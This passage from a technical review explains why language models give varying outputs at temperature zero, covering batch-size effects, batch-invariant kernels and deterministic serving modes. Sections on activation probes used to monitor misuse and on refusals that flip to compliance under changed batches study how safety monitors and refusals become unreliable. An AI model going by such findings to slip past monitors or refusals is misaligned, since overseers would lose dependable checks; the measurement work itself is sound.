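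Running everything in 32 bits roughly doubles the memory and time that a model needs. A method called LayerCast reduces the memory cost by storing the weights of the model's linear layers in bfloat16 and converting each weight matrix to 32 bits just before the multiplication that uses it. Only one converted matrix has to exist at a time. All the arithmetic happens in 32 bits, where rounding steps are 65,536 times finer than in bfloat16.

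LayerCast used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It makes flips rare but doesn't eliminate them, because the order of addition can still vary.

### Where the probabilities move

Researchers can also measure changes in token probabilities too small to change which token is chosen. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities that four open models gave to possible next tokens. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions, on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei chip. They stopped each comparison where the runs first diverged, so they compared only probabilities that followed the same text.

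Across the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each position varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger changes were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Probabilities near 0 and 1 hardly changed.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. With only two possible tokens, the first has probability

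p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(1) − z(2)))).

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If rounding changes the gap between the logits by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only about 0.1 points.

The pattern was similar on all four chips, in all four models, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because some write longer answers or more often give the top candidates for the next token nearly equal probabilities. If so, a researcher could use the token probabilities from one run to estimate the risk that a rerun will differ.

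However, the range from 0.1 to 0.9 is too wide for that purpose at temperature zero. A token with 70% probability and a rival with 20% both fall within it, but the margin between them is 1.25. The largest margin at which Khan and R saw answers diverge was 0.375, which corresponds to a split of only about 59% to 41% between two candidates. The wider range matters more at higher temperatures, where any change in a probability can affect which token is drawn.

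Fu and colleagues found more variation at larger batch sizes, while Yuan and colleagues found more at smaller ones. But the studies compared different things. Fu's group changed the other prompts in the batch on one GPU, whereas Yuan's group, in this comparison, changed the number of GPUs.

### Expressing the variation as a temperature

Outsiders can often measure only the text that a closed model produces. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure variation among repeated outputs on a familiar scale. They sent GPT-4.1-nano each of 200 questions 100 times at temperature zero and cut off every answer at 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one.

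Next, they ran a small open model under stable conditions at many known temperatures and looked for the temperature at which its answers agreed about as often as the served model's. One reference model gave 0.05 and another gave 0.10, which they averaged to 0.075. With 30 questions each, the estimates were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok-3-mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers to each question were all identical.

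These figures are rough, since changing the reference model doubled the first estimate. The 32-token limit also gave outputs few chances to diverge, so Claude Sonnet 4's perfect agreement might not hold for longer answers. Although the result is expressed as a temperature, rounding can only reverse near-ties between tokens, whereas sampling at 0.075 occasionally picks a token that is clearly less likely than the top one.

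### Probes that read a model's internal state

Some safety researchers use activation probes as well as a model's text. Probes are small classifiers whose inputs are activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each token. They need little extra compute because the model computes activations anyway, and some companies use them to watch for misuse. But a developer usually trains a probe under one serving configuration, and the server may then run the model under another.

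*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect of such changes with 768 probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe learned either to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or to spot spam text messages. Khatri trained the probes at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested them at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 and in other formats.

In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations a distance of about 1% of their size. In float16, the shift was about eight times smaller, which matches that format's three extra bits of precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the models had almost exactly the same prompt activations at every batch size.

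When a probe read the last token of the prompt, these shifts hardly mattered. Its accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Verdicts changed more often when the probe read a token that the model had written:

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the two runs' tokens matched | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
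| 10th | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes gave steady results even though the generated text varied. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th position the tokens differed in 25%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same change altered none of these tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

A developer could avoid most of the changes by running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions and probing that pass. The probe's reading of a given transcript would then be repeatable, though a second request might still produce a different transcript.

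Khatri's tasks were easier than most safety monitoring. Khatri expects probes for deception or misuse to be more sensitive, because they usually have to keep false alarms very rare and deal with more borderline cases. Khatri's batches were also smaller than those on a busy server.

### Refusals that change with the batch

In a safety test, the most important change may be from refusing a harmful request to carrying it out. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for such changes in three small open models. It kept the prompts, weights and greedy decoding the same and varied only the serving conditions, mainly the batch size. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempted jailbreaks and questions about bias, while other prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

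Automatic scoring appears to have overstated how often safety results changed. It found changes in 0.51% of them and 0.14% of the other results, but Kadadekar checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. In many of the rest, the model had refused both times in different words and the software had scored the two refusals differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's judgment.

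The apparent difference between safety and other prompts also disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where results for the two kinds of prompt changed about equally often. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. A model's safety training method didn't predict this rate, but how often its text changed at all did, with a correlation of 0.91. Researchers can therefore use text changes as a warning sign, since comparing two texts is easier than judging whether each is a refusal.

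Kadadekar also reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed. With standard kernels, 22 scores changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, like those Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, no scores or texts changed. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these particular changes, though the test used only models with at most 3 billion parameters on one kind of GPU.

Other studies find much higher rates because they change the settings on purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model treated 32% of 876 harmful prompts inconsistently. It used 20 combinations of seed and temperature, so most of the variation presumably came from random sampling.

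It also uses a different measure, counting a prompt if any of the 20 results disagrees with the others. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, independently on each try. Two tries will disagree 9.5% of the time, but 20 tries will include at least one disagreement 64% of the time, so rates from the two measures can't be compared directly.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to decide which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful. The judge is usually a hosted model run at temperature zero, so its verdicts on the same text can vary.

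In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four judges on Google's cloud platform. Ten models had each answered the same prompts once, and Ayyagari saved the answers so that only the judging could vary. Each judge then compared every answer with a fixed reference answer ten times. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons.

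On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Gemini's flips were concentrated in about one in eight comparisons, where the flip rate was around 40%. Ten verdicts that split 8 to 2 or 7 to 3 have about the same flip rate.

A judge's flip rate depends on what it compares. In a pilot, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, about 20 times its rate in the full study. The pilot compared two related Gemini models, while the full study compared each model with an old version of GPT-4, so the pilot probably included more closely matched answers. Ayyagari also changed the judge's required verdict format after the pilot, which may have contributed to the difference.

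The study doesn't identify the cause of the flips. The platform could also have reused some stored responses, in which case the true rates would be higher.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares changes at temperature zero with those from deliberate sampling. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at a temperature of 1 to 2.8% at zero, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At zero, GPT-4.1-mini still judged 7 of the 29 questions inconsistently, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

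### Changed wording, changed answers and changed averages

These studies measure changes at three levels, and a large change at one level can accompany a small one at the next. Atil and colleagues separate wording from answers by counting how often all ten runs gave exactly the same text and how often they gave the same choice. Neither GPT-4o on the band-name task, with examples in the prompt, nor Mixtral on college math gave the same text in all ten runs on any question. GPT-4o still made the same choice every time on 95% of the questions, while Mixtral did so on only 7%.

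*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded requests, reports variation in outputs, scores and safety readings. Under greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, though some of those changes may have come from the judge, which is also a hosted model. One of the main summary scores varied by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model.

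Averages usually move less than individual results because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a fraction *f* of *N* yes-or-no results changes between two runs, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score typically moves by about

√(f / N).

For Khatri's probes at the 20th token, *f* was 2.76% and the larger test set had 1,066 examples, so the formula gives about half a point, compared with a measured average of 0.31 points. On a test with 30 problems, such as AIME'24, the score would typically move by 8 points if 20% of the results changed.

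*MemCode* (2026), a paper about memory for AI agents, reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini on a larger test of 1,540 questions. The total scores were within 0.84 points, or 13 questions, of each other. Scores on the questions that required combining several facts varied more, by at least 2.8 points, because there were fewer of them.

Rankings can be less stable than the scores behind them. Ayyagari found that the two Claude Sonnet judges changed their own top three or top five in roughly half of the pairs of runs. Gemini produced the same sets of top models in all ten runs, even though single verdicts could change across thousands of comparisons.

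The formula also fails if changes mostly go one way. Khatri's changes were almost evenly split, with 6,671 verdicts changing in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Kadadekar's were less balanced, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way across the 15 models. In a separate test of mixing different requests in one batch, 28 of 31 changes were toward the unsafe answer. That test could only have detected an overall effect of 4.7 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller shift toward unsafe answers.

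## September 2025: the batch-size explanation and the first full fix

By mid-2025, researchers had measured the variation many times, but most people still blamed thread timing for it. On September 10, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab published a post arguing that the main cause was changes in batch size. They also rewrote a few kernels and got a large open model to give the same answer in all 1,000 runs.

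### The case against thread timing

Thinking Machines Lab calls the thread-order explanation the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes several people who had repeated it, including a participant in the 2021 Codex thread. Yuan and colleagues also wrote, in their paper on number formats, that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum. But their results can be explained without thread scheduling, because the batch sizes and GPUs they varied can change the order of addition even if thread timing has no effect.

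The main counterexample to the thread-order explanation is the repeated multiplication mentioned earlier, which gives the same bits a thousand times in a row. The test meets both conditions of that explanation, because the GPU runs many threads at once and the numbers are in bfloat16, which rounds coarsely.

The order in which threads finish doesn't affect the result because the kernel fixes in advance which partial sums it combines at each step. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, a guide to one of NVIDIA's software libraries, describes the usual method. Each thread adds up its own numbers, small groups of threads combine their totals, larger blocks combine the groups' totals, and a last step adds up the blocks' totals. The library also offers a faster mode that uses atomic adds and doesn't guarantee a fixed order.

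A model's forward pass rarely needs atomic adds. It usually has enough separate sums for each part of the chip to compute a whole sum by itself. When it doesn't, a kernel can split a sum and still combine the parts in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab names one common operation that does use atomic adds, the backward pass of FlashAttention, a popular attention kernel. Backward passes compute how to change a model's weights, so they run during training, not when a server answers a request.

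Gond and colleagues also report that the kernels in a forward pass use no atomic reductions. In its documentation for cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix multiplication, NVIDIA promises the same bits on every run if the software version, the GPU architecture and the number of processing units stay the same. A user found this passage after complaining about changed results in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

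### How a repeatable server gives varying answers

The post lists four statements that seem to contradict each other but are all true:

| Statement | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic | Kernels with atomic adds combine numbers in whatever order the threads finish |
| The kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic | They combine numbers in a fixed order, so the same input gives the same bits |
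| A server's forward pass is deterministic | It is a chain of deterministic kernels, so the same batch gives the same outputs |
| Users of the server get nondeterministic results | A user supplies one request, and other people's requests determine the size of the batch |

A server can be deterministic and still give a user different outputs for the same prompt, because the output depends on the whole batch. The user can't see the other requests in the batch, which change from minute to minute.

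Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, give a formal version. Leaving out the things that stay fixed, such as the weights and the hardware, let F(x, B) be the output for prompt *x* when the rest of the batch is in state *B*. A deterministic server always returns the same F(x, B) for the same *x* and *B*. Batch invariance requires more:

F(x, B) = F(x, B′) for every pair of states B and B′.

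Position invariance lies between the two. *CoRun* (2026) defines it as a request's result staying the same when its place in the batch or its neighbors change, provided the batch's shape does not. Gond and colleagues list cuBLAS matrix multiplication and the usual normalization kernels as position-invariant but not batch-invariant. With those kernels, a request's result depends on how many tokens share the batch but not on what they are. Their list also includes an operation with neither property, ring-based all-reduce, which adds up partial results from several GPUs by passing them around a circle.

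The batch size on a public server changes with the number of requests. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature zero, and points out that it also applies to servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs. Xin and colleagues tested this directly by changing only the load on a server running SGLang with its standard settings. The server's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems, or 2.5%.

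PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for a widely used machine learning library, had already warned programmers that the first result from a batch of matrix multiplications may not match, bit for bit, the same multiplication done alone. The post added the connection between this warning and daily changes in server load.

It also demonstrated the effect in a few lines of code, reproduced in *Notes & Learnings*, a reader's commentary. The code multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, then repeats the multiplication with that row inside a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by as much as 1,669.25.

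That difference is around 0.1% of the largest results, which reach about 1.7 million. The example still exaggerates the usual effect because its inputs are evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, so a running total can reach about a billion before positive and negative products cancel. Neighboring 32-bit numbers are 64 apart at that size, so each addition can introduce a large rounding error.

Bakshi (2025), in *Batch Size Causes BertModel Forward Pass Divergence*, found the influence of shape by accident while comparing two versions of PyTorch on a small search model. The versions gave noticeably different results on 10 of 29 batches, whose texts were 77 to 90 or 194 tokens long. They agreed on all the batches with texts of 61 to 73 or 115 tokens, and they also agreed on the other ten once Bakshi cut those texts to 70 tokens. Bakshi compared software versions, not repeated runs, but the result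 fits the idea that a library switches methods at certain shapes.

Bakshi also quotes a caveat from the post. Thinking Machines Lab tells readers to assume that every matrix multiplication program gives identical results each time it runs on the same input, then adds that this is "not totally true" and holds only for most common ones. So the argument that thread timing isn't the cause applies to typical serving software, but an operator with unusual kernels could still have outputs that vary with both thread timing and batch size.

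### One sum, split several ways

Suppose that a kernel has to add 256 and seven ones, and that it rounds to bfloat16 after every addition, so that 256 + 1 gives 256 as before. The total depends on how many cores share the work, where a core is one of the hundred or so processing units on a GPU:

| Division of the eight numbers | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One core adds all eight | 256 | 256 |
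| Two cores add four each | 256, 4 | 260 |
| Four cores add two each | 256, 2, 2, 2 | 262 |

The exact answer is 263. Each way of dividing the numbers among cores gives the same total on every run, regardless of timing. But a server that used one core when busy and four when quiet would return 256 under heavy load and 262 under light load.

With 32-bit running totals, the differences are much smaller. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post about the Thinking Machines work, adds up 1,000 random numbers in that format. Adding them in pieces of 256 gives −48.028275, and adding them in pieces of 250 gives −48.028282. The 57 piece sizes tested between 64 and 512 give only five different totals. This resembles what Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw in a whole model, where several batch sizes shared one arithmetic path.

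The fix is to split each sum up the same way at every batch size. Operations that handle each number separately, such as multiplying a list by a constant, need no change because they don't add anything up. In a typical model, only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention need the fix.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the numbers neither grow nor shrink too much from layer to layer. For a list *x* of length *D*, it computes

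RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / √((x₁² + … + x_D²)/D + ε),

where γ is a list of learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reduction is the sum of squares.

The standard approach gives each token to one core, which adds up all *D* squares itself. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several tokens in turn. The order of addition for each token never changes, so this approach is already batch-invariant.

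With one token per core, a batch of 10 tokens would leave 104 of the 114 cores idle on the GPUs that Gond and colleagues used. Engineers therefore often write kernels that split each token's sum among several cores when the batch is small. Splitting the sum changes the total, as in the example with 256.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix leaves the cores idle on small batches. These finish quickly anyway, so the slowdown is tolerable. Alternatively, a kernel could split every sum into the same pieces at every batch size and combine them in the same order. That keeps more cores busy on small batches but adds unnecessary steps on large ones.

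### Matrix multiplication

In a model's matrix multiplications, each token in the batch contributes a row of *K* numbers, and the kernel computes *N* outputs for each row. Each output is a sum of *K* products. The kernel divides the table of outputs into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which adds up all *K* products for each output in the tile.

If the table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and the tiles are 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, too few for 114 cores. A method called Split-K uses more of the cores by dividing the *K* products for each tile among several cores and adding their partial sums at the end. Libraries such as cuBLAS use the shape of the matrices to determine whether to split the work and into how many pieces. The table has one row per token in the batch, so the batch size affects both choices.

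Batch size can also affect the order of addition by changing which instructions the GPU uses. GPUs have circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one instruction. A library may use a different block size for a small batch, or skip the tensor cores for a single token. Each instruction adds its products in its own internal order.

The fix is to compile one version of the kernel, without Split-K, and use it for every shape. The code reproduced in *Notes & Learnings* uses 128 by 128 tiles in bfloat16 and processes the products 64 at a time. With 10 tokens in the batch, only 10 of the 128 rows in each tile are used, but the sums for those tokens are the same as in a full tile. The released code automatically substitutes these kernels for PyTorch's standard ones, so nobody has to rewrite the model.

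Thinking Machines Lab found that its kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, with the largest losses at very small batch sizes. It argued that Split-K matters less in language models because *N*, the number of outputs per token, is always large. This argument is only partly convincing, because if *N* is 4,096, a batch of up to 128 tokens makes just 32 tiles, which would leave most of a modern GPU unused.

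Gond and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown when they tested the same kernel on a matrix multiplication from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. CuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion, or 63% less. They say the batch-invariant kernel is slower because it lacks Split-K and doesn't use several features of recent GPUs that cuBLAS does. Thinking Machines Lab had described its kernel as unoptimized. The two groups probably tested different chips or matrix shapes, so the 20% figure is best read as one early result, not as the general slowdown from batch invariance.

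### Attention

Attention lets a token use information from earlier ones. The kernel compares the token's "query", a list of numbers, with the stored key of every earlier token and turns the results into weights. It then multiplies each stored value by its weight and adds up the results. This sum gains a term with every new token.

Servers also process text in pieces of varying size. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a server reads 100 tokens in prefill and then writes 50, so the keys fall into different groups than if it had read all 150 at once. Attention is batch-invariant only if the order of addition for a given token does not depend on how many other tokens from the same text the server processes with it. Two things commonly break this rule.

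One is the layout of the stored keys and values. Some kernels, including one in the serving program vLLM, handled cached and new tokens separately. Suppose such a kernel works in blocks of 32, and the cache holds 80 tokens when the server processes 48 new ones. The cached tokens take three blocks (32, 32 and 16) and the new ones take two (32 and 16). All 128 tokens processed together would fill exactly four blocks, so the sums would be split at different points. The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list.

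The other is how kernels divide the work during decode, when each request has only one new query. That is too little to keep a GPU busy, so the kernel splits the stored keys and values among several cores. This method, Split-KV, saves too much time to give up. But kernels normally choose the number of splits based on how many cores are free, which depends on the batch.

Always using the same number of splits seems like an obvious solution, but it doesn't work. Take the 1,000th token of a text and a kernel that always makes four splits. If the server processes this token last, there are 1,000 keys, and each split has 250. If it processes the token together with the next 24, there are 1,024 keys, and each split has 256. (The token ignores the 24 keys that come after it, but the splits have moved all the same.)

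Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each split instead and let the number vary:

| Rule | 1,000 keys | 1,024 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Always four splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |
| Always 256 keys per split | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |

Under the fixed-size rule, the boundaries come after keys 256, 512 and 768 in both cases. The extra 24 keys in the last split have zero weight for this token, so adding them changes nothing.

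### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect of these repairs, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The model generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at temperature zero. With standard kernels, it produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

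All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, according to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. The larger group split further after that.

The most common text accounts for 7.8% of the answers. The earlier formula, (1 − p)^L, gives this share if each token has about a 1 in 400 chance of departing from that text, which is close to the lowest flip rate that Chu and colleagues measured. But the actual chance varied widely from token to token, since no answer departed in the first 102 tokens and 8 did at the 103rd.

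With the repaired kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused all the variation in this test. The result alone doesn't show whether batch size or thread timing changed the order, because the new kernels prevent both from changing it. The evidence against thread timing is the repeated multiplication, the absence of atomic adds, and tests such as Khan and R's, in which single requests gave the same output every time on ordinary software.

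Thinking Machines Lab also timed the repaired kernels, but on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One GPU generated 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Other developers soon reduced the remaining slowdown, much of which came from attention code that the team hadn't yet optimized.

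LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of the serving program SGLang, reports a slowdown of 61.5%, which matches an increase from 26 to 42 seconds. Lu's *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) misreads this as a 61.5% drop in speed, from 1,000 to 385 tokens per second. A job that takes 61.5% longer runs at about 62% of its former speed, so the rate would fall to about 620 tokens per second.

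### What this means for expert routing

Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the experiment also tests the routing explanation. The repairs changed how the server added numbers without changing the router's rules, and the variation disappeared completely.

Expert swaps may still have contributed to the 80 different texts by amplifying rounding differences. But without those differences, the router's scores and the choice of experts were identical in every run.

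Capacity limits on experts can change an answer even when the arithmetic is perfect. The identical answers suggest that the server had no such limits or never reached them. If it processed many copies of the prompt together, their tokens would have gone to the same experts at the same time, so a limit would probably have had visible effects.

Xin and colleagues state that a full guarantee requires batch-invariant kernels, a rule for selecting kernels that does not depend on the batch, and a model in which each request's output mathematically depends only on its own input. A model with capacity limits fails the last condition.

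Chann's explanation of GPT-4 therefore remains possible but is no longer needed, because a mixture-of-experts model can produce 80 different answers to an ordinary question from standard kernels and a changing batch size alone.

### Matching generation and training

Thinking Machines Lab also wanted exact arithmetic to make reinforcement learning more stable. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually generate the answers with separate software built for fast serving. The serving and training programs use the same weights but different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

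The simplest training methods are "on-policy", meaning that they assume the answers come from exactly the model being trained. If the probabilities differ, the trainer is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. A common correction, importance weighting, multiplies the influence of each answer by

p_train(answer) / p_generate(answer),

which is the product of the same ratio for every token in the answer.

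Small differences can compound in this product. If the ratio is 1.0001 for each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 1.105. If it is 1.001, the product is about 2.7. Many methods avoid computing the whole product and work with one token at a time. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Dang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a first-order approximation to the real goal. It works well only if the two programs nearly agree and the answers come from a recent version of the weights. In the example, adding the deviations to 1 gives 1.1 instead of 1.105 for the smaller ratio, but 2 instead of 2.7 for the larger one.

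*Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes three versions of a Thinking Machines Lab training run on math problems. With ordinary kernels and no correction, the model's reward collapsed after a sudden jump in the loss near step 318. With importance weighting, training stayed stable, and the KL divergence between the two programs was around 0.001 with occasional spikes. This is about the gap that Ma and colleagues measured between SGLang and Megatron. In the third version, the two programs used identical arithmetic, so the divergence was exactly zero throughout, and training was stable without correction.

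One run of each kind is not much evidence, and importance weighting also prevented the collapse, but other teams have since found similar benefits from exact matching. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact matching led to a higher reward within 100 steps on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, although the run was 2.4 times slower. Xin and colleagues found that with standard kernels, a trainer reproduced the exact probabilities of only 1% to 48% of the generated tokens. Their bfloat16 training run collapsed with those kernels and stayed stable when the two programs matched.

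To achieve this match, the trainer also has to add in the same order as the server, which batch-invariant kernels alone don't ensure. The vLLM team checked every kernel call in both programs and reused the server's kernels in the trainer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that the probabilities can still differ if the two programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs, because this also changes how the sums are split.

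## September 2025 to 2026: deterministic modes in serving software and what they cost

Operators usually run open models with a serving program such as SGLang or vLLM. By January 2026, both programs had an optional mode, based on Thinking Machines Lab's work, in which the other requests in a batch don't affect an answer. These modes were slow, so other researchers looked for faster ways to get the same guarantee.

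### SGLang's deterministic mode

LMSYS announced SGLang's deterministic mode on September 22, 2025, twelve days after the Thinking Machines post. An operator turns it on with one option when starting the server. It uses Thinking Machines Lab's kernel for matrix multiplication, along with attention kernels that SGLang's developers adapted.

Besides better kernels, SGLang needed a new way to cut long prompts into chunks, because where it cuts normally depends on other requests. In LMSYS's example, two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, and the server processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. It would normally take the whole first prompt and fill the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second. The attention kernel works in splits of 2,048 tokens, so this cut falls 144 tokens into a split, and a longer or shorter first prompt would move it. In deterministic mode, the server cuts each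 prompt only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so the first chunk holds 8,048 tokens and leaves 144 places empty.

The mode also works at temperatures above zero. Ordinary sampling code can give a request different random numbers when the batch changes. SGLang instead computes a random number for each candidate token from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

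Xin and colleagues tested a 2026 version of this mode and found that sampled outputs still changed in all 20 cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, an option that excludes unlikely tokens. The outputs were stable when every request used plain temperature sampling.

LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials for each type of prompt and batch. In the hardest test, standard SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Jobs of 256 requests took 24% to 55% longer in deterministic mode, depending on the attention kernel and the length of the text. The average slowdown for the two faster kernels was 34%.

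LMSYS compared this with the 61.5% slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's test. But that test used a different serving program and much shorter answers, so better software may not explain the whole difference. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

At launch, the mode worked only for dense models on one or two GPUs. The order of addition doesn't matter with two GPUs because each contributes one partial sum, and a + b always equals b + a in floating-point arithmetic. With three or more, the order can change the result. SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* later added a sample configuration for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. SGLang now also supports the mode on newer AMD chips and Huawei's Ascend chips.

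### vLLM's batch-invariant mode

In vLLM, an operator turns on the deterministic mode by setting an environment variable before starting the server. The mode's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels it beta. An older version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series GPUs. The current one adds some older NVIDIA GPUs and certain AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested the mode with dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

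vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, a list of planned work, still included prefix caching and speculative decoding. Xin and colleagues have since run the mode with prefix caching turned on, so that part seems to work now.

The documentation gives no figure for the slowdown. *CoRun*, a 2026 paper from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, reports that one decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with vLLM's deterministic mode. Matrix multiplication caused most of the increase. In the paper's tests, the mode cut throughput by as much as 74%.

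Xin and colleagues compared both modes with standard settings on two models, using four GPUs. Depending on the workload, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as with standard settings in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. One likely reason for the difference is that SGLang had switched to a faster matrix multiplication kernel, while vLLM still used a slower one.

These ratios are so large partly because requests have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

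1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

If a server can finish 20 requests per second and 12 arrive, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is an eighth of a second. A mode that cuts capacity by 30%, to 14 per second, quadruples that time to half a second. Real servers batch requests, which complicates the calculation, but their delays also rise steeply as capacity approaches the arrival rate. Xin and colleagues saw the largest gaps in runs where requests arrived faster than the slowed server could finish them.

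Gond and colleagues measured both effects on an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When all the requests were available from the start, the mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. When requests arrived over time, it raised median latency from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 per second.

SGLang's mode has become faster since then. Xin and colleagues found that their newer version ran 1.76 times as fast as the one in Gond's software. On the same model and arrival rates, it increased median latency by only 39% to 49%, although they also used a different GPU variant.

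### DeepSeek's own kernels

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch invariance into its own software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, describes kernels for both training and inference that produce bit-for-bit identical output for a token wherever it is in the batch.

For attention, DeepSeek stopped using Split-KV, the method that divides one text's keys and values among several cores. Without it, each core handles a whole text, which can leave many cores idle at the end of a batch. With 114 cores and 120 texts, for example, the first round handles 114 texts, and the second uses only six cores for the remaining six. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel for the last round, which assigns several cores to each text but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

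For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and mostly stopped using Split-K. It reports that other optimizations make up for the lost speed in most major cases. One multiplication has only 24 outputs per token and still needs Split-K when batches are very small. In that case, the kernel saves each partial sum separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

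The report calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible, but gives no timings with this claim. Xin and colleagues' results make the claim plausible for matrix multiplication. When they put DeepGEMM and their own fixed-order kernels for adding results across GPUs into a standard server, GPU time per token rose by only 0.6% to 2.8%. So a lack of optimization, rather than batch invariance itself, probably caused most of the 63% loss that Gond and colleagues measured for Thinking Machines Lab's multiplication kernel.

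DeepSeek wanted these kernels so that training and inference would match exactly and engineers could trace problems more easily. Its report doesn't present them as a feature for customers.

### Checking tokens after generating them

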